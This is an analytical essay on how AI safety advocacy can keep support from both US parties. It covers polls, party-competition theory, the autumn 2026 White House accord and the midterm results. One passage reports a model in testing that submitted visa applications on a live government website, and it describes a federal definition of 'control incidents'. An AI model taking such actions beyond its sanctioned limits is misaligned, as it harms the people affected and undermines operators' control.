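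1. AI safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan, with no institutional opinions on unrelated subjects and no endorsements except perhaps over AI safety.
2. The more public someone's role in AI safety, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
3. The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The essay's main evidence is climate change, where it argues that activists who commented on every other progressive cause confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a broader progressive agenda. This probably blames activists too much, since politicians and fossil fuel companies did more to divide the parties on climate. But the memo about effective altruists that circulated in the White House shows that opponents look for unrelated causes to exploit.

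A coalition loses little by following these rules when the other cause is housing or foreign policy. The rules are less helpful for jobs and data centers, which are connected to AI. A campaign against data centers could slow AI development, so a supporter of a pause might consider it essential, while the residents involved may care only about their electricity bills.

One commenter replied that the left is AI safety's natural ally because it already wants to restrain the technology. The commenter argued that people who shunned the left joined AI companies to work on safety and ended up enabling a race between those companies, and that left-wing politics would have made them warier of the profit motive. The essayist answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so rejects the premise that it could become extremely powerful. When the commenter pointed out that the left is a broad group,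 the essayist acknowledged that prominent figures such as Sanders take the risk of extinction seriously.

The essayist also argued that AI safety needs Republicans because they hold power. Even after the midterms, they still hold the presidency. Working with Sanders is compatible with winning Republican support if the movement has equally visible Republican allies, but not if it adopts the rest of his programme.

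Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the greater danger is having too few allies. He told Transformer that AI safety could never match the industry's money and influence without organised constituencies behind it. He sees threats to jobs, children and privacy, as well as the race towards dangerous AI, as "symptoms" of unaccountable investors and executives. This gives the coalition a common opponent, but he is also asking members to accept a particular critique of capitalism. One reader of the article warned that conservatives would see "just one new piece of a broader lefty-activist omnicause".

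### The case for narrow groups

Leicht would like more narrow groups like Encode, such as groups for workers or artists. Such a group is less likely to take up other causes, because its members joined over a specific issue. Its mistakes would do less damage to expert groups, since the public would not see it as primarily an AI safety organisation. Separate groups also avoid losing supporters who agree with one cause but not the others, because a parent can support one group without endorsing what the rest want.

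Narrow causes sometimes lead to broad laws. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose father campaigned after her death over the harmful content Instagram had shown her. Public concern about children helped produce the Online Safety Act, which imposed wide duties on online platforms, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. But a British government with a majority can pass and extend such laws far more easily than a US one. Even the extended law deals mainly with harm to users rather than loss of control over AI.

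Leicht's own objection to a mass movement also applies to narrow groups. A union that wins protection for its members' jobs has little reason to use its political influence to push for testing models for dangerous abilities. Narrow groups also disagree with one another. Gage notes that construction unions want the jobs that data centers create, and that child safety groups are fighting digital rights groups over age checks. Narrow groups could apply much of the public pressure, but someone would still have to persuade them to back rules on catastrophic risk, and it is unclear what they would want in return.

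### Which causes widen support

The table replaces the invented numbers in the earlier example with real poll results. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 72% of voters in each party supported safety tests before release. The table combines that figure with support for three other positions from polls described earlier, again assuming that views on the four positions are independent.

| Position added to safety tests | Support for it alone (Democrats, Republicans) | Estimated support for both (Democrats, Republicans) | Estimated gap |
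|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing AI technology with adversaries | 61%, 72% | 44%, 52% | 8 points, with Republicans higher |
| Opposition to new data centers in one's area | 69%, 54% | 50%, 39% | 11 points |
| More federal action on the climate | 87%, 31% | 63%, 22% | about 40 points |

The polls used different samples, so these estimates are rough. They suggest that climate policy would be by far the most divisive addition, and that limits on technology for China and other adversaries would appeal most to Republicans. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

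Children's safety is probably the best cause to add. Messages about it performed consistently in Trippenbach's test, and liability for harm to children was popular with both parties' voters in the Institute for Family Studies' experiment. Demanding liability seems safer than demanding age checks, which already divide the movement's potential allies.

People in both parties also worry about jobs, but some remedies divide them. Hawley has put job losses "at the top of the list" of AI's risks and worked with the Democratic senator Mark Warner on a bill to track them (Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*). People can support tracking losses without agreeing on what to do about them. Borwein's study suggests that heavy regulation to prevent them is more divisive. Concern about jobs could also give AI safety some political protection. Leicht, in *The Devil You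 Know*, argues that David Sacks could safely attack AI safety advocates because they had no senators of their own, whereas dismissing fears about jobs or mental health would have angered powerful Republicans.

Criticism of corporate power can appeal to both parties too. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats have both warned about how much capital and influence a few companies hold. But the activists whom Gage calls AI populists also campaign against autocracy and climate costs, and many Republicans would hear the campaign against autocracy as an attack on Trump. Conservatives in the Engagious groups mistrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, so a demand that companies report dangerous incidents should appeal to them more than a demand to rein in the technology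 industry.

Opposition to data centers brings in the most people but needs the most careful handling. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes progressives and Trump supporters turning out together against data centers over environmental harm and energy costs. Environmental harm was the strongest motive in the British trial, but it is also the issue on which Democrats and Republicans in the United States differ most in what they expect from AI. An alliance with these protesters would probably keep more Republicans if it campaigned on electricity bills and local consent and left climate policy to other groups.

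## When the other party follows instead of opposing

Donors, messengers and unpopular allies can each push Republicans away from AI safety. But politicians also want to win elections, so a party sometimes changes its position when most voters agree with its rival. If Republicans responded to Democrats this way, a mass movement that won over Democrats first could later lead Republicans to support AI safety too.

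### Lovely's four examples

Garrison Lovely thinks that when an issue is popular, the other party usually follows instead of opposing. He argues that when a policy is unpopular, criticism from the other party hurts the leader responsible and gives that leader a reason to retreat. He thinks Trump may be the only person who can bring about a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and that persuading him will probably require a dramatic rise in the issue's salience. Many of the people with the largest audiences are partisans, so Lovely would welcome their help. His post of 30 November 2026 gives four examples, each in a sentence or two.

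The first is tariffs. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, and a week later he suspended the highest rates for most of them. Democrats had attacked the tariffs, but investors were also selling shares and government bonds. That November he lifted tariffs on beef, coffee and other foods, ten days after Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia in campaigns about the cost of living. The November retreat fits Lovely's account better. The April retreat is a poor guide to AI because investors would probably push the other way. Lovely expects Trump to resist anything that might hurt the stock market. Trump never gave up on tariffs, either. When the Supreme Court struck many of them down in February 2026, he imposed others under a different law.

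In January 2026, federal agents carrying out an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis shot and killed two US citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Senate Democrats refused to fund the Department of Homeland Security without new limits on its agents, and the administration announced the end of the operation in February. Strong opposition from Democrats did not stop Trump from backing down. But some Republicans had also demanded an investigation, and millions of people had seen videos of the shootings. Ending an unpopular operation is also easier for a president than signing a law his donors dislike.

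Joe Biden's border policy is the clearest case of a leader moving towards the other party's position. Early in his term he relaxed several of Trump's rules, and Republicans attacked him for it until he left office. In 2024 he backed a stricter Senate compromise, which Republicans blocked after Trump urged them to. Biden then restricted asylum by proclamation, but got little credit from voters. A party that benefits from a dispute may prefer to keep it going, even when its rival is ready to give way. Democrats may have felt a similar temptation over AI. In May 2026, POLITICO reported that many of them wanted to wait and see whether they would regain power before advancing AI legislation.

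Lovely's last example is Flock, a company whose AI-powered cameras read licence plates. Lovely writes that when Senator Bernie Sanders came out against the cameras, many right-wing users responded with posts such as "Bernie sucks, but this is based" ("based" is slang for admirable). Sanders promised a bill in late August 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Sanders Vows to Introduce Legislation to Stop Flock’s “AI Mass Surveillance”*). Two weeks earlier, Merica (2026), in *The bipartisan rise of Flock cameras as a political issue*, had reported that Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, was campaigning against the cameras. Sanders did not win over Republicans like Self, who already opposed the cameras, but he evidently did not drive them away.

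The two parties also proposed different remedies. *Bipartisan backlash against a technology that has been abused by law enforcement* (Meyer, 2026) reports that Sanders's bill would largely bar federal agencies from using the cameras and deny some federal grants to places that allow them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on the cameras and promised a bill to regulate them. Sanders replied that regulation would not work well. *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (Ludwig, 2026) describes a Republican bill that would limit how police use the data but leave the cameras in place. ABC News reported that Trump opposed any regulation of the cameras.

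The examples show that criticism from a rival party doesn't always harden a leader's position. But Lovely chose them to make that point. Republicans moved the other way on climate change, and any theory of party competition has to explain both outcomes.

### Competition for the median voter

The classic argument for adoption comes from the economist Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose voters hold views on AI rules from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban), and each votes for the nearer party. The median voter, with half the electorate on either side, is at 6. Democrats stand at 7 and Republicans at 2, so everyone above 4.5 votes Democratic and the Democrats win. If Republicans move to 5.5, the dividing line rises to 6.25 and they win. Democrats then have to move closer to 6, and the parties converge.

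This assumes that voters care only about AI, know where the parties stand and believe them. In a real election, most people vote on other things, so what matters is how many votes each position would actually move:

net gain from adopting = (share in favour × share of them who would switch votes over it) − (share against × share of them who would switch votes over it)

Suppose 75% of voters favour a testing rule and 25% oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 4% of opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a candidate who adopts the rule gains 0.75% of the electorate and loses 1%, so opposing it is the better choice. If the share of supporters who would switch rises to 3%, adopting the rule gains 2.25% and still loses only 1%. A mass movement could raise that share without changing anyone's opinion of the rule, which is why Lovely emphasises salience.

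### Meguid's three responses

The political scientist Bonnie Meguid added salience and issue ownership to this kind of theory in a 2005 article and the book *Party Competition between Unequals* (2008). Meguid studied how large parties in Western Europe responded to small ones that campaigned on a new issue, such as green and radical-right parties. A large party could ignore the issue, adopt the small party's position or oppose it. Each response changes the distance between the parties, how much voters care about the issue and which party they associate with it.

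| Response | Effect on salience | Effect on issue ownership | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Lowers it | Little change | Few voters care yet, and other parties also stay quiet |
| Adopt | Raises it | Can pass to the adopting party | The position is popular and the rival does not yet own the issue |
| Oppose | Raises it | Strengthens the rival's claim | The rival is taking votes mainly from someone else |

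A European party could gain from opposing a small rival because the publicity hurt a third party. The French Socialists, for example, attacked the National Front in ways that helped it take votes from the mainstream right. That motive is largely absent in the United States, where no comparable third party competes over AI. Republicans might still gain by opposing AI safety if opponents of AI safety rules care more about them than supporters do, or if a fight with Democrats brings out Republican voters. Otherwise, their best strategy under the model is probably to ignore the issue while its salience is low and adopt it once they can no longer ignore it.

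Adoption works best before voters associate the issue with the other party. Republicans still had time in September 2026, according to *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026). The article cites a poll of competitive districts and states in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of AI, social media and large technology companies. Alex Jacquez, a former Sanders adviser, called AI "a true jump ball". Winsor warned that Hawley could outflank the Democrats on AI before the 2028 presidential election.

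A party that adopts a rival's issue can choose its own remedy. In 2003 George W. Bush signed a law adding prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Democrats had long campaigned for such coverage, but Bush's version provided it through private insurers and barred the government from negotiating prices with drug companies. Republicans could adopt AI safety in a form that many of its advocates would consider inadequate.

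### What holds a party back

Donors, activists and a leader's own promises can lead a party to oppose a cause even when supporting it would win votes. Industry money should make opposition more attractive, but it constrained parties less by October 2026 than it had a year earlier. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the industry's main super PAC had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. It had even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim expects the group to return in 2028 with a "much more partisan" plan, which could make it harder for Republicans to support AI safety.

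Activists matter because they turn out in the primary elections that choose a party's candidates. In POLITICO's May poll, Trump voters who identified with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% preferred safety even if China moved faster. A Republican who backs safety rules would face a divided base, with no clear majority against the rules.

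A leader who has publicly rejected a policy usually looks weak or dishonest when adopting it later. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September, but many Republicans in Barber and Pope's experiment followed him in either direction, so he can probably reverse his position with less political damage than most politicians. Other Republicans have less freedom because, until he changes his position, supporting strict rules puts them at odds with a president who can endorse their primary opponents.

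### Divisions among Republicans

Trump's critics on AI include some of his party's most conservative members. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed his efforts to preempt state AI laws and tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". Senator Marsha Blackburn argued that states had to protect people until Congress passed a law that could replace state laws. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

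The White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed a safety bill with transparency requirements. The bill's sponsor, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, complained about interference by an "unelected federal bureaucrat". Utah is heavily Republican, so the administration was not simply rejecting something Democrats wanted, and it would have objected to regulation even if Democrats had not backed safety rules. The dispute was also partly about whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. DeSantis's side is weaker on that question, since POLITICO found that 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set AI rules and only 24% wanted to leave them to the states.

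The split was visible in Congress too. Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", while John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Steve Bannon and Sanders both called for more oversight that week (Hale, 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*).

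More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously (Raw Story, 2026, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*). That is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans then in Congress, though reporters did not ask them all. Others followed Trump after he attacked the idea of guardrails on 14 September (Boudreaux, 2026, *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*).

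In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers said Dario Amodei's essay had convinced him that AI development must slow down. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, answered that Rogers would put Trump's wishes first. A Republican who takes up AI safety may therefore struggle to get credit for it while the party's leader opposes it.

### The administration's shift in autumn 2026

The administration already had a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models, under an order Trump signed on 2 June, but kept the details confidential. On 9 September a group of advocates asked it to publish them (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Days later, Trump called the warnings a hoax.

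On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House, and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord left open the possibility of future laws, and Amodei said it was only "a start". The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

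In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to continue the work (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its first case came within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The force then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

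The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, in charge of designing a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other incidents, and commissioned a study of risks including "model control and accountability". Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reporting, but they discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

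The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices cover monitoring, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI system, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. AI safety advocates have warned about something close to this for years.

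The AI task force discussed standards for developers on 12 November, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). But on 3 December the Justice Department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, though it would prosecute crimes involving AI. Smalley notes that the administration was facing criticism from the public and some Republican lawmakers (*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026).

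### Whether this counts as following

In Meguid's terms, Trump went from opposing the issue to partly adopting it. Within a month of calling the danger a hoax, his administration was telling companies to report models that acted without instructions. Democrats had spent September demanding action, so this counts against the view that Republican leaders will reject whatever Democrats demand.

But he did not adopt their remedy. The accord, the reporting practices and the earlier review system all depend on companies' cooperation, and Vice President JD Vance praised this preference for working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A voluntary scheme can be a step towards a law or a way to avoid one. In 2002 George W. Bush set a voluntary target for slowing the growth of US greenhouse gas emissions,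 and the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views on climate change continued to grow.

It is also unclear what moved Trump. The accord followed a series of safety failures at AI companies, and the demand for incident reports followed one at Anthropic. He might have responded to those failures even if Democrats had said nothing. The administration's conduct is therefore good evidence that it could no longer ignore the issue, but weak evidence that Democratic pressure caused the change.

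### What to look for in 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so they can force Republicans to vote on AI. Basu predicted in September that agreement on federal regulation was unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won. The table lists the actions to expect from Republicans if they are following Democrats on AI safety and if they are opposing them.

| Evidence | If Republicans follow | If Republicans oppose |
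|---|---|---|
| Votes on required safety tests and incident reports | At least half of Republicans in each chamber vote in favour | Fewer than a quarter do |
| Republican bills | They include binding duties and penalties | They mainly preempt state laws or keep safety measures voluntary |
| The Super Intelligence Force | Trump asks Congress to make incident reporting compulsory | Reporting stays voluntary after the 120 days end in mid-February |
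| Republican-led states | They pass safety laws without White House resistance | The White House fights them, as it did in Utah |
| Platforms and candidates | State parties and presidential contenders call for safety rules | They attack AI safety as a Democratic cause |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Until the national parties write new platforms in 2028, state parties and early presidential candidates are the best guide. Votes on Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would be a poor test, because many Democrats may oppose it too. A vote on a bill that everyone expects to fail would also be a poor test, because legislators risk nothing by supporting it.

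Republicans vote against many regulations regardless of who proposes them, so a low number of Republican votes would not prove that Democratic support had put them off. The evidence would be stronger if Republicans who backed testing rules in 2026 rejected similar ones once Democrats led the effort, or if they supported a bill from Hawley and opposed a nearly identical one from a Democrat. But if Democrats made AI safety one of their main causes and Republican votes for binding rules still increased, the warning about polarization would be wrong on its central point.

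Trump could also veto a bill that most Republicans in Congress supported. Lovely would then be right about the party but wrong about the president, whose cooperation Lovely considers essential. Lovely's argument would fail more completely if voters came to care much more about AI and Republican voters still wanted rules, but Republican leaders united against those rules.

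## What the 2026 midterm elections tested

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some groups that wanted stronger AI rules supported candidates from both parties. Others attacked politicians close to the AI industry, nearly all of them Republicans. Every politician they attacked lost. Because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, many of those Republicans would have lost anyway, so the defeats are only weak evidence that the second approach works better.

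### How the groups campaigned

Public First supported Democrats through one super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans through another, Defending Our Values. Its industry rival, Leading the Future, also supported candidates from both parties. By July it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and nothing opposing them, compared with $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing them, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending.

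Nearly all of the $8 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million backing him (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and publicly rebuked both sides for their spending (Rogelberg, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him, and that the backlash made him competitive (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Public First's larger spending could explain his rise just as well.

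Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together tried to make AI a campaign issue and the industry's money a liability. In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of advertising against the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California, all of whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The same day, Semafor reported that Guardrails Action had threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. The article's headline, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026), presented the threat as coming from the left.

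*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two larger networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their advertisements largely avoided AI. Public First's results therefore show at most whether its money could help elect Republicans who might later support AI regulation, not whether promising such regulation wins them votes.

Groups that wanted stronger rules outspent the industry. Gage counts $44.4 million from them and $27.9 million from the industry's side in federal filings up to 6 November. Stan cites another tracker that puts the total for AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats.

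### Results by party

The table shows how the general-election candidates named in Gage's guide fared.

| Group | What it did | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Supported candidates of both parties | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Attacked candidates | None attacked | 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attacked candidates | 1 lost | 4 lost |
| Leading the Future (competitive races only) | Supported candidates | None | 3 lost |

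The Democrats on Public First's list who won were Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. The Republicans on the list who lost were Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only Republican on the list who won.

Party alone predicts almost all of these results. A guess that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eight of Public First's nine candidates and for nine of the ten people the other two groups attacked.

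In Florida the usual alliances were reversed. Public First used AI safety money to back the Republican, Singer, while Leading the Future used industry money to back the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who still won.

A network's overall success rate is a poor guide to its influence, because the network can support candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

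### How much a perfect record proves

All ten people targeted by Tomorrow Together or Guardrails Alliance lost, and nine of them were Republicans. Supporters of this approach could describe its record as 11 out of 11 because Tomorrow Together had six targets and Guardrails Alliance had five, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, since he was on both lists.

If each of the nine had the same chance of losing without the groups' advertisements, and the races were independent, then:

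probability that all nine lose = (chance that each one loses)⁹

| Chance that each Republican would have lost anyway | Probability that all nine lose |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |

The results were correlated, because a national swing helps or hurts all of a party's candidates at once. Suppose a huge Democratic year and a milder one were equally likely, and each Republican had a 98% chance of losing in the first and a 62% chance in the second. Each would still have an 80% chance of losing overall, but the chance that all nine lost would be 42%, compared with 13% if the races were independent.

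The record is also weak evidence that advertising had an effect of realistic size. If the advertisements raised each Republican's chance of losing from 80% to 85%, the probability of nine losses in independent races would be 23%, about 1.7 times the 13% probability if they had no effect. Both groups also chose their targets, and a group that wants a reputation for winning has reason to choose politicians who are already likely to lose.

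Not every targeted candidate had looked likely to lose. Senator Roger Marshall lost in Kansas, where Democrats had not won a Senate race since 1932, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. A year earlier, giving him an 80% chance of losing would have seemed absurd. But the defeat of Graham, whom neither group had targeted, was about as surprising in South Carolina. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate.

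Gomez's defeat is the most interesting case because he is a Democrat, so a swing towards Democrats cannot explain it. His opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, is a democratic socialist who attacked him from the left. However, Gomez had only narrowly beaten another left-wing challenger in 2022, so he was vulnerable before AI became an issue.

Researchers could learn more from vote shares than from wins and losses by comparing each candidate's share with a prediction based on the district's past votes. Nine candidates would still be too few to reliably detect a small effect. If results typically miss the prediction by 4 points, the average for nine candidates is uncertain by about 1.3 points (4 ÷ √9), and chance could easily hide an effect smaller than about 2.6 points. To test whether its advertisements worked, a group could randomly choose which of several similar districts to run them in.

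### Local votes on data centers

Ballot measures are a better test than candidate races of whether opposition crosses party lines, because no candidate's party appears beside the question. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 restrictions or statements of opposition that passed, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development.

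Ohio had 21 of the measures. Urbana, Piqua and Upper Sandusky banned all data centers, and Defiance banned those using more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). All four towns are in counties that Trump won by more than 30 points in 2024. In parts of Adams County, where Trump took about four in five votes, voters accepted zoning rules to control where data centers could go, even though rural conservatives often dislike zoning.

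Evidence suggests that Republican support for data center bans was much broader than the bans needed to pass in Republican towns. If 65% of voters are Republicans and everyone else favours a ban, it needs the support of only about 23% of the Republicans (15 ÷ 65). Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having a data center built in their community. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in how they voted in the places that passed restrictions (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes*).

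These towns were unusual. Many had measures on the ballot because residents were already fighting a project, and half were in one state. Still, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of people across Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centers.

The votes are encouraging for people who want a mass movement, because many Republican voters kept opposing data centers even though Trump promoted them and Democrats campaigned against them. But residents can see a data center's drawbacks for themselves, unlike the risk of losing control of AI. Opposing a local data center also doesn't imply support for testing AI models, and that opposition may hold up less well against an argument about China than it did against Trump's promotion of data centers.

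### How much AI influenced votes

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and CBS News also found that data centers were a major factor for over half. But in an NBC poll in October, only 3% had named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that 1% said AI was what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option.

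These results are compatible. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call six of them major, but when they have to pick one, they usually choose something like the cost of living. Rating questions overstate how many votes an issue moves. Questions that allow only one answer understate it, since worries about data centers are partly worries about electricity prices, which voters may count as part of the cost of living. Most of the Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican, so their opposition rarely outweighed their party loyalty.

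In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Transformer judged that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. That seems right. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, argued instead in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails. Polls do show that voters want rules, but a vote against an unpopular president is not a mandate for any particular AI rule.

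### Democrats and data centers

One part of the warning about partisanship came true when Democrats used a popular AI issue against Republicans. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight counted 136 races for federal office or state governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It had found only two such advertisements mentioning large technology companies between 2020 and 2024. The group wants Democrats to campaign this way, and its count includes messages about taxes and corruption as well as AI. But winners repeated similar messages in their victory speeches, several of which Hendrix (2026) collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*. In one of them, Brown said "I do not work for data centers."

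Voters may already be starting to see the issue as the Democrats'. A Hart Research exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). Climate Power has an interest in that result, and a party that is winning nearly everywhere tends to lead on most issues.

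It is less clear that campaigning on data centers won Democrats extra votes. Reason noted that Democrats who advertised on the issue tended to do worse than those who did not, though this may be because candidates in harder races were more likely to try it. Republicans had also moved towards the Democrats' position, which left less to campaign against. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, grew more sceptical of data centers before losing to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium.

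The parties are divided over data centers, but not over every AI issue. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Tying safety rules to the fight over data centers could endanger that agreement.

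### Republican allies and the choice of strategy

Public First did not gain many Republican allies in Congress, but the election is weak evidence against working with both parties. The four Republicans it backed who lost were running in a bad year for their party, and nothing suggests that voters punished them for their views on AI. None of the four was a sitting member of Congress, so their defeats removed possible future votes for AI safety rather than existing ones.

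The more useful lesson may be to support Republicans in safe seats, since those who need Democratic-leaning voters are the first to lose in a bad year. Safe seats are mostly decided in primaries, where advocates would have to persuade conservative voters. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, showed that this is possible. Axios reported in June that he had won his race for the state Senate after months of publicly defying the White House, which opposed his safety bill.

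Advocates had little reason to regret most of the Republican losses in the House. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day, 13 had scores that Newsweek counted as strongly pro-AI. To tell whether voters punished them for supporting the industry, one would need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar scores. Mike Rogers, a Republican who had said in September that AI development must slow down, also lost. Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence, beat him in the Michigan Senate race. Advocates gained a stronger supporter there but lost a Republican who might have made a slowdown sound less like a Democratic idea.

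Attacking the industry's allies may still deter other politicians, even if the advertisements changed few votes. A politician cannot tell exactly why ten people lost, and may decide that the industry's money is not worth the risk. But a campaign whose targets are nearly all Republicans also gives Republican leaders a reason to treat its cause as hostile. The attack on Gomez only partly counters the charge of partisanship, since defeating him did not help a Republican.

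Some Republicans concluded that their party should compete for the issue. Two days after the election, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that Republicans could win the issue by 2028 if they wrote Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies into law. Other Republicans will find this more persuasive if they believe the party lost seats because of AI, and Buchanan's 1% gives them an easy reason to doubt that.

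## Mass movements that kept support in both parties

AI safety groups came out of the midterms with few new Republican allies in Congress, but one election is limited evidence. Several earlier American movements kept allies in both parties for a decade or more while seeking laws that had powerful opponents. Others began with support in both parties and lost it in one.

### The Anti-Saloon League

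The Anti-Saloon League campaigned to close saloons and, from 1913, to ban the alcohol trade by constitutional amendment. It began in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 and became a national organisation two years later. Its mass base was Protestant congregations, especially Methodist and Baptist ones, which supplied money and voters.

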